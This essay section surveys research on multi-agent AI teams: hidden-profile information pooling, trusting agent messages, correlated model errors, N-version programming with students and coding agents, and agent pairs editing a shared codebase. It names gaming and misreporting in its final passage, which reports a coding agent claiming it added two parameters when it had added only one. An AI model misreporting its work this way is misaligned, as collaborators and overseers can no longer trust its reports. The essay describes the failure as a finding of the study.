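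So the result depends on details that nobody knows how to measure in a real engineering problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicates Hong and Page's models, concludes that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Studies of actual groups suggest that ability matters more in at least some engineering work. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, ability tends to matter more than diversity when problems are technical or mathematical and hard to solve.

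### Whether breakthroughs need different agents

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep breakthroughs will come from groups of epistemically diverse agents, which approach problems and evidence in different ways. They think AI companies are wrong to aim for a single superintelligent model. They say a diverse group explores more possibilities, is slower to settle on a wrong answer, and can let some members pursue unlikely ideas while others stay cautious.

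Research on stomach ulcers is one example of settling on an answer too early. For decades, most researchers blamed excess acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept investigating bacteria, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. A thousand copies of one model might all have read the 1954 study and stopped investigating bacteria.

This is a good reason to want variety, but the claim that breakthroughs need it is much stronger. The paper's historical cases, including DNA and the COVID-19 vaccines, are all successes of varied communities, so they can't show how a uniform group of equally able researchers would have done. The paper also presents Hong and Page's theorem as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on difficult problems. In 2019, Singer and other researchers showed that this depends on the problem and warned against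 reading such results too broadly.

Singer and Garzino Demo list three ways to make agents differ: more randomness in a model's word choice, different roles or perspectives in the instructions, and different underlying models. They doubt that one model can properly criticise itself by playing several roles, because all the roles share the gaps in the model's training. But they also write that assigned perspectives can bring the benefits of diversity with only one model. The experiments so far support their doubts. Personas didn't make the GPT-4.1 teams more creative, and they made the teams that Muralidharan and colleagues studied less accurate.

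Using different models has better support. In the experiment by Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, the mixed team clearly beat three copies of o3-mini, though with strategies made for the mixed team. Mixing models has a drawback, however, if one model is much better than the others. Hong and Page themselves cite earlier work in which diverse groups tended to beat the best individual as long as the other members were nearly as good. A company whose own model is far better than any other it can get may lose more in ability than it gains in variety by mixing models.

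Such a company could keep its best model and give the copies different materials to read or different approaches to explore. This can't produce an idea that the model is incapable of generating, but it may stop half of the copies from writing compilers.

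## Pooling private knowledge in hidden-profile experiments

If a developer gives copies of a model different material to read, each copy has information that the others lack. This only helps if the copies share the facts that matter, and they may fail to identify which facts those are. Human teams have the same difficulty, and psychologists have studied it since the 1980s with tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts given to every member favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold alone.

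### Groups of people

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

Some groups got all of this information. In the other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that A looked bad to each member. Everyone read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good points, a different two for each member. In one version, everyone also read all four of B's good points but only one of his bad points. Each member therefore had reason to prefer B, although together they knew enough to see that A was better.

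Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Talking didn't correct the members' first impressions. In the version that favoured B, 61% of members preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the others might have different information.

Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. In a group of four, a fact everyone knows then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact only one member knows. Stasser and Titus add that people mostly mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer, who in a hidden profile is usually the wrong one.

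*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with full information. It also notes that larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts, without necessarily bringing up more of the private ones. The made-up probabilities give the same pattern, since in a group of eight a shared fact comes up 94% of the time but a private one still comes up only 30% of the time. The extra talk about shared facts doesn't seem to help much. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three choose between two professors, and only the amount of private information discussed affected the quality of the decision.

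Disagreement helps. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. All 19 groups with full information chose the best one, compared with 35% of the 116 groups with divided information. Among the latter, the result depended heavily on what the members thought at the start:

| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
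|:--|:--|
| All the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 26% |
| Different candidates, one of them right | 62% |

Groups whose members began in disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups that began in agreement. One of the groups that began in agreement didn't mention any facts about the candidates. Its members just compared preferences and picked the candidate they all liked. Copies of one model are probably prone to this, since they will often start with the same opinion.

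### Where to evacuate a village

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the hidden profile into a benchmark for AI agents called HiddenBench. In one of its tasks, four agents play the leaders of a village that faces a flood. They have to decide whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four agents know seven facts, and each also has one fact of its own:

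| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|:--|:--|:--|
| West City | A bridge over the river leads there. The hotels are ready and have supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the supply truck. |
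| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. A mudslide blocks the trails. The school is usable but lacks privacy. | |

North Hill looks worst from the shared facts. It has a mudslide, and its school lacks privacy, while the other two places have open roads and would welcome the villagers. But if the river is just below the bridge and the dam is about to release water, the bridge will flood. If a fire blocks the truck that was heading to the tunnel, the tunnel route is probably blocked too. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway.

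The task is hard because each private fact seems harmless on its own, so the agents have to mention facts before they can see why they matter. A river below a bridge is normal, and a supply truck on its way is good news. Agent 4 knows about a massive fire but doesn't know where it is.

Li and colleagues gave this task and two similar ones to 24 groups of four people, who chatted by text for up to 15 minutes, and to groups of four agents running GPT-4.1. The table shows the average share of members who chose the right answer.

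| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| People | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at working out the answer from all the facts, but worse at pooling them. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between the first and last columns for people, and a little under a third for the agents.

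The agents' instructions handicapped them by limiting each message to one or two sentences and not mentioning that the other agents had different facts. Telling them that their facts differed raised their score from 0.233 to 0.367, and telling them to share all their information raised it to 0.467. These are useful gains from a sentence of instruction, but both scores are still far below 0.733.

### Results on 65 tasks

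The full benchmark has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with only their own share. Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups with divided facts scored 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%.

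Models that did well on the tasks alone didn't reliably do well in groups. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% when given all the facts. Groups running GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, did no better after talking than before. The weaker models tended to agree on a place before they had shared their private facts, while Gemini-2.5-Pro pointed out when a fact was new to it and asked for others.

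Larger groups did worse. Groups of three GPT-4.1 agents scored 51% after discussion, groups of four 32%, and groups of seven 2%. However, groups of different sizes had different tasks, and every size except four had only five to seven tasks. Each member also had a private fact that the group needed, so a group of seven had to bring out more facts than a group of three. If every fact had an 80% chance of coming up, all three would come up 51% of the time and all seven 21%. The fall from 51% to 2% is steeper than that, so having more members may itself have lowered scores, but the test can't separate that effect from the effect of needing more facts.

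Two further experiments on 18 of the tasks show where the groups went wrong. In the first, the researchers attached each agent's facts to its opening message. GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. So the agents could combine the facts once they saw them, but had failed to share them.

In the second experiment, the agents had to follow a short procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each summarised the strongest evidence and what was still uncertain, and voted. GPT-4.1 groups scored 80.0%, and two Gemini models scored 72.7% and 74.3%. It probably helped that each agent had very few private facts, so sharing one or two per round would cover them. An agent that has just read 5,000 lines of code has a much harder time choosing what to share.

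Assigned disagreement was less dependable than real disagreement among people. Making one of four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score on the three handmade tasks from 0.233 to 0.492, but it lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 0.889 to 0.306.

A more elaborate remedy is to have a program direct the discussion. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a controller asks every agent after each message how likely it thinks each answer is. If the group is getting more confident without new evidence, the controller has an agent challenge the leading answer. If the agents are repeating themselves, it asks the one that has spoken least for a fact that nobody has mentioned. The controller improved accuracy across 12 models, and groups using it sometimes outperformed groups in which every agent had all the facts. However, it takes a lot of computation because it tries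 out the possible next messages before adding one to the discussion.

### Stronger models and an unreliable scout

The strongest models in HiddenBench came out in 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic published a similar test of newer Claude models. Groups of four agents made decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property. Each decision had two options, and the group succeeded if a majority voted for the right one. Each model had 400 attempts. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of them, and groups running the other models succeeded in 17 to 36%. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

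Most of these models still did worse than the 50% a team would get by flipping a coin, though Mythos 5 was a big exception. Anthropic found that performance rose with the model's general ability, whereas Li and colleagues had found no reliable link, perhaps because they compared models from several companies. Treating the HiddenBench scores as a permanent limit on agent teams would be a mistake, but even Mythos 5 lost about 15 points when the facts were divided among four agents.

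An agent that readily accepts what one colleague tells it should do well on these tasks, but it is also easier to fool. Anthropic tested this separately by having one agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of several routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. The reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing that one scout's reports contradicted the others'. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%.

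In a hidden profile, an agent should let one colleague's fact outweigh what everybody else seems to think, whereas in the scout test it should disregard one source that disagrees with the rest. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would fix one problem and make the other worse. People handle this partly through institutions. For example, a court discounts testimony from someone with a stake in the case but still protects a lone witness. People who mislead their colleagues also lose their reputation, but an agent that starts fresh on every job doesn't have one.

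The lying scout, however, contradicts what other scouts have seen, while the agent who knows about the dam disputes only the others' conclusion, not their facts. An agent could therefore accept new facts that fit the others' observations and check those that don't. This wouldn't catch a liar who invents something nobody else can check, but Mythos 5's results on the two tests suggest that an agent can do reasonably well on both.

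### The flag game

How much agents should trust one another also depends on how they communicate. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), of NTT Research and Harvard, studied this in *Flag Game* with a simple puzzle. Each agent sees a different small piece of a country's flag. Some pieces are enough to identify the country, while others fit many flags. The agents then exchange guesses about the country.

When every agent saw all the others' reports in every round, prompts that encouraged agents to take those reports more seriously raised the share that ended with the right answer from 0.54 to 0.81. When agents talked in random pairs, moderate encouragement worked better than strong encouragement. Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an NTT Research article on the work, says the prompt that encouraged the most trust did worst. An agent that hears from only a few others can easily hear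 mostly wrong guesses. Models also differ in how easily other agents' messages sway them. When a piece of flag could belong to only one country, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 stuck to the right answer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it as more of the messages it received named another country.

Pavlova and Tanaka then varied the size of the group from 4 to 128 agents, all running GPT-4o and talking in pairs. The share of agents with the right answer peaked in groups of 16 and declined in larger ones. In one example using the French flag, four agents didn't have enough evidence between them, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru. Peru's flag has red, white and red stripes, so an agent that sees only the white and red parts of the French flag could easily mistake it for Peru's.

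The researchers' explanation is that larger groups are more likely to include misleading as well as decisive evidence. For example, suppose 10% of the pieces of evidence convince an agent of the right country and 2% convince it of a particular wrong one.

| Agents in the group | Chance that someone has convincing evidence for the right country | Chance that someone has convincing evidence for the wrong country |
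|:--|:--|:--|
| 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 73% |

The group of 16 has a good chance of including an agent that has the right answer and none that is confidently wrong, so the right answer can spread to all the unsure agents. The group of 64 will usually include agents on both sides that won't change their answers, and each side keeps winning over some of the undecided agents.

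This explains why large groups split, but it explains less well why they become less accurate. Pavlova and Tanaka note that if undecided agents copied both sides equally readily, the average share with the right answer would keep rising with group size. In their model, that share peaks only if the mix of evidence varies from flag to flag, so that the two sides are about equal on some flags. In *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, Pavlova offered Engelland (2026) another explanation, that in a large group you mostly talk to people who already sound like you. That may be true of people, but it doesn't fit this experiment, which paired agents at random.

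The decline may also matter less in practice than it seems. The score is the share of agents who end up right, so a group that splits 60 to 40 for France scores only 0.6, although a majority vote would give the right answer. Each agent also remembered at most eight messages, far fewer than a real system could keep. And large groups were less likely to agree on a wrong country. Pavlova and Tanaka think a split can be safer than a false consensus, because some members still hold the right answer. A split also gives a human supervisor a reason to look more closely.

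Mixed teams also did best here. Among teams of eight whose members saw all of one another's reports, the best combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Alone, the two models recognised about the same number of flags, but GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece of the flag it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag couldn't contain that piece. GPT-5.4 was still the better manager. When a manager that saw no part of the flag had to decide from the others' reports, GPT-5.4 was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o about 48%.

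### Giving one agent all the facts

A team of AI engineers can often avoid having to pool private knowledge by giving one agent all the information. In the evacuation task, for example, one agent could be shown all 11 short facts. A developer can copy several agents' notes into one context in a second, which a human manager can't do with her colleagues' memories. In both HiddenBench and Anthropic's test, a single agent given all the facts did much better than a group that had to share them through discussion.

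The team can still divide the work of finding the facts. Li and colleagues give the example of a system failure in which one agent watches the network logs, another the hardware sensors and a third the software errors. If the relevant records fit in one context, the three agents can collect them at the same time and a single agent can diagnose the failure. It is safer to give that agent the records than summaries of them. Someone summarising the evacuation facts might well leave out that the truck was heading to the tunnel, because that seems unimportant to anyone who doesn't know about the fire.

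This stops working when the records are too long for one context, or when some agents have data that others aren't allowed to see, such as a customer's files. Silo-Bench, a benchmark that splits information among many agents, measures the resulting losses. In these cases the agents have to decide what to pass on, and the experiments suggest that they should list their facts before anyone proposes an answer. A developer can also let the deciding agent search the full records. But the agent can't find what nobody recorded, so it helps if every agent writes down failed tests and odd results as it works, including those that seem harmless.

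## Catching errors and the 27-version experiment

A team can still make mistakes after its members have shared all their facts. Another advantage of having colleagues is that one of them may notice the mistakes.

### What human reviewers catch

The most thorough kind of software review is the formal inspection, in which several people study a program separately and then go through it together. In published figures collected in Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004), formal code inspections typically found about 60% of defects, and informal reviews about 25%. Many companies now use a lighter process, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into the shared code. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) classified review comments at Microsoft and found that only about one in seven concerned a defect. About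 twice as many suggested ways to improve code that already worked.

Programmers who work in pairs can check each other's code as they write it. *The Effectiveness of Pair Programming* (Hannay et al., 2009) combined the results of experiments on this practice. On average, pairs wrote slightly better code and finished sooner than individuals, but used more working hours in total. Pairs wrote better code mainly on complex tasks, where they used considerably more hours than individuals. On simple tasks, they finished faster but wrote worse code. The paper also found signs that experiments with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

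One check usually misses many bugs, so the obvious remedy is to add reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their misses are independent, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of bugs escape all three. Engineers hoped for the same effect from N-version programming, in which different people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps.

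### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

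The researchers then ran every version on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested several million times. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. The programs were very good by this strict standard. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 of the million tests.

If the versions fail independently, their failure rates determine how often two or more should fail together. With failure rates p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails a given test is

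P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

Subtracting this and the chance that exactly one fails from 1 gives the chance that at least two fail, which is about 126 tests in a million. In fact, two or more versions failed on 1,255 tests, ten times as many, and eight versions failed on two of those tests.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, one way to find out whether three points lie on a straight line is to measure the angle at one of them, which should be either 0° or 180°. More than one student checked for only one of these values. The mistake made one version fail 231 tests and another 37, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis appeared at both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up bad habits from the same teachers.

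Majority voting still helped a great deal. Groups of three versions failed about 40 tests in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version. But if the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed only about one test in a million, based on the published failure rates.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis called the student programmers' process "casual" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the final tests. He and his colleagues also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and pointed out that their own programs had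 few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a vote goes wrong when a majority of versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause this if the input is hard. They found no test of independence in the UCLA work. They also argued that the UCLA specification, which was 64 pages long while theirs was six, reduced diversity by telling the programmers which algorithms to use.

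This is only one side's account, but there was also a fairly independent test. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected 20 versions from four universities and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The programmers had followed a method close to UCLA's. According to the reply, the group's paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, also concluded that the versions did not fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults in the original programs and concluded that minor changes in working conditions would do little to prevent the ones that cause versions to fail together, though the critics may still be right that a better process produces fewer faults.

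Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as the maximum of one failure in a billion hours that regulators expect of critical aircraft systems. They never claimed that it was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at that level of reliability, no experiment could show that the versions are independent.

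### The mathematics of shared mistakes

A blind spot that all the reviewers share can make extra reviewers almost worthless. Suppose again that each of three reviewers misses 30% of bugs, but that 20% of all bugs lie in a blind spot where none of them would ever look. They miss the other bugs independently, 12.5% of the time. Each reviewer looks exactly as good as before, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%. But the share of bugs that escape all three is now

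0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%

This is more than seven times the 2.7% that escape independent reviewers, and a thousand reviewers of this kind would still miss 20%. If a much worse reviewer, who misses half of all bugs but at random, replaces the third one, only 10.6% escape. A mediocre reviewer with different weaknesses can therefore help more than another good one with the same weaknesses.

There is a similar calculation for estimates that a team averages, such as how long a project will take. If n estimates have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have correlation r, then averaging them reduces the random error as much as averaging this number of independent estimates:

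n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, ten opinions count as 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand count as 3.3. Adding more people to a team can't raise this number above 1/r.

This formula uses only the correlation between pairs, which doesn't determine how often all members of a group are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help with a problem that all of them get wrong. However, the 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a real failure by every model.

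### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Across 71 models this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

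The random baseline makes the result look more dramatic than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. Lattimer and colleagues cite this study when they say that a team of agents running the same model has less independent judgment than a team of people. They may well be right, but the multiple-choice data include no human answers for comparison.

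*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a rough comparison. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

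Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on this and two similar sets of questions. This comparison favours people, because people decided what counted as correct. However, the models did no better on a separate test with fixed right answers, where nine of them were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites earlier work in which the usual figure for people is 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

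It matters a lot whether models become more alike as they improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, that is halfway between 82% and 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. CAPA refines this calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model gives to each answer instead of only its first choice.

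Researchers sorted 130 models into five levels of accuracy and compared models from different developers within each level. The more accurate models were more similar to each other. Nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' actual accuracy.

Newer evidence on programming suggests the opposite. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems and recorded which tests each program failed. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, but the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The results may differ because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and a strong model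 may choose only the most plausible of them, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. The studies also measured different things, since two models can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. So it is too early to say that better models generally share more errors.

### The experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five coding tools and 23 models, and asked for each program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the one million tests.

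The table compares the two experiments. The figures for independent versions are calculated from the published failure rates.

| Tests failed, out of a million | 27 human versions | 48 agent versions |
|:--|:--|:--|
| Average single version | 702 | 387 |
| Two or more versions together | 1,255 | 429 |
| Two or more together, if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
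| Majority vote of three, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents wrote better programs on average, but voting helped them much less. It removed about 94% of the failures in the human versions and 66% in the agents' versions. In both experiments, a single bad version accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better versions can outvote it. Voting also removed most of the other failures in the human versions, but it left most of those in the agents' versions.

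Most of what remained seems to come from one mistake in geometry. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but a much smaller circle, whose diameter joins the two end points, contains all three. The versions that failed at least one test form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both versions failed exactly the same tests, and many of those 121 paired versions from different tools and languages.

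The experiment used only one specification, and it is a famous one, so the models may have learned the same faulty solution from published discussions of it. Still, the experiment shows how badly agents from several companies can do when their mistakes overlap. Ron and colleagues are more optimistic, emphasising that 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single versions, and that agents make extra versions cheap to produce.

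### A fresh context, a different model or a different role

The simplest remedy is to give the work to a copy of the agent that hasn't seen how it was produced. An agent that rereads its own work has its earlier reasoning in its context, including any errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in the context can mislead models even on questions they were initially confident about. A reviewer with a fresh context avoids this problem but still has the knowledge gaps left by the model's training.

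Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest how much those gaps matter. They calculated how much reliability a majority vote would add if the programs failed independently, and then how much of that gain the vote actually delivered:

| Five programs from | Share of the possible gain |
|:--|:--|
| The same model | 24% |
| Different models | 44% |
| The same style of prompt | 42% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

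Copies of a model sometimes catch what other copies miss, especially if they look in different places. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, one set of agents searched assigned parts of the code, while a much larger team running the same model chose where to look. The first set found 21 flaws and the team found 266, but only 12 were the same, so the team missed nine flaws that its own model could find.

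Using a different model helps more, but changing the company doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Accuracy also matters. If two reviewers wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose both reviewers accept 30% of false claims and r is 0.36. Then about 16.6% of false claims get past both. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%. Keeping r at 0.36 but using a second reviewer who accepts 20% of false claims reduces it to 12.6%.

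These two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which compared pairs among 15 models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 in pairs from the same family and 0.26 in pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, against 9.8%), and it was slightly higher with a second way of reading the verdicts. A developer choosing a reviewer should therefore test which model catches the most errors missed by the model that wrote the work, and not just pick one from another company.

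Assigning a different role seems to have the least effect, at least when only the wording changes. Nogueira and colleagues asked for unconventional solutions, but this had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. Rewording the instructions left Kohli's nine judges equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.17 independent ones, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. A role may work better if it gives the reviewer a different task, such as checking individual steps, as in the experiment by Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues.

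### What automatic checkers miss

Persuasion and fatigue don't affect a test suite or proof checker, so it can catch errors that every member of a team would miss, but only if they break a rule that somebody has written down. All the programs in both launch-interceptor experiments had passed 200 tests, but 21 of the 27 human versions and 21 of the 48 agent versions later failed at least one of the million tests.

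Checkers are also better at catching some errors than others. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a 2024 debugging benchmark in which seeing the results of running code helped models fix syntax errors and references to things that didn't exist, but not errors of logic. This makes sense because a syntax error stops the program and produces a message showing where the problem is, while a program with the wrong formula may run and give a wrong answer.

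Tests can miss the same cases as the program they check. In their reply, Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. An agent that thinks the smallest circle enclosing three points always passes through all of them may write a test that expects this, and its faulty program will pass. Even a proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions, and those definitions may be wrong.

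Some checks don't require anyone to know the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. When two models both accepted a false claim, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the cases, depending on the set-up. It can't detect the rest, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected its opposite. Similarly, when separately written programs produce different outputs, at least one must be wrong, but programs with matching outputs may share an error, such as using the wrong circle.

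## Coding agents sharing one codebase

On most engineering projects, everyone changes the same codebase, so they have to make their code fit together. Agents that write separate versions of one program don't have to do this.

Programmers who share a codebase usually work on separate branches. Each programmer takes a copy of the code, changes it, and opens a pull request to have the changes merged into the main version. Version-control software such as Git does the merging. If two branches change the same lines in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict, which somebody has to resolve. A merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program. For example, if one branch renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name, the changes affect different lines, so Git merges both and the program crashes when it reaches the call.

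Coding agents already produce conflicting changes in ordinary work. According to *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79% of agents' pull requests overlap in time with other pull requests. A replay of 747 pairs of pull requests produced merge conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. The replay didn't run the merged programs, so it missed any changes that merged cleanly but broke the program.

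### Two agents and two features

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested whether agents can avoid such clashes by talking to each other. In each of the 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages, two agents must add different features to the same code. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes all the tests, but the features tend to need changes in the same places. The researchers' own separate solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, so much of the difficulty lies in making them fit together.

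Each agent works on its own copy of the code and is told only about its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's code. When both finish, a program merges their work and uses a small language model to clean up trivial conflicts, such as different indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

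| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|:--|:--|:--|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 5% |

The paper's summary says that GPT-5 and Claude agents solved 25% of tasks when working in pairs, about half the solo rate. This slightly overstates the loss, since the pairs solved 58% and 55% as many tasks as the single agents. But the pairs still did clearly worse, even though each agent in a pair could take up to 100 actions.

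Removing the messages made almost no difference. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of the tasks with or without them, although some agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on communication. The messages did prevent merge conflicts. With only an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 20.4% of the time when they could communicate and 13.9% when they couldn't. But the clean-up steps fixed enough of the conflicts in the work of pairs that couldn't communicate to eliminate this advantage.

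The agents mostly discussed where to edit and said too little about what to write. In one task, two agents were extending the same function in Jinja, a library for producing web pages. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed who would edit which lines. But they never settled whether a new option called case_sensitive should be on or off by default, and the task failed.

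### One failed exchange

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and traced each failure to poor communication, a broken commitment or a wrong belief about the partner agent. In one exchange that involved elements of all three, an agent promised to add two new parameters, fallback_processor and max_batch_size, to a constructor (the code that sets up a new object). It later reported that it had added both on line 26. After the merge, the constructor had only fallback_processor, and the tests crashed when they used max_batch_size.

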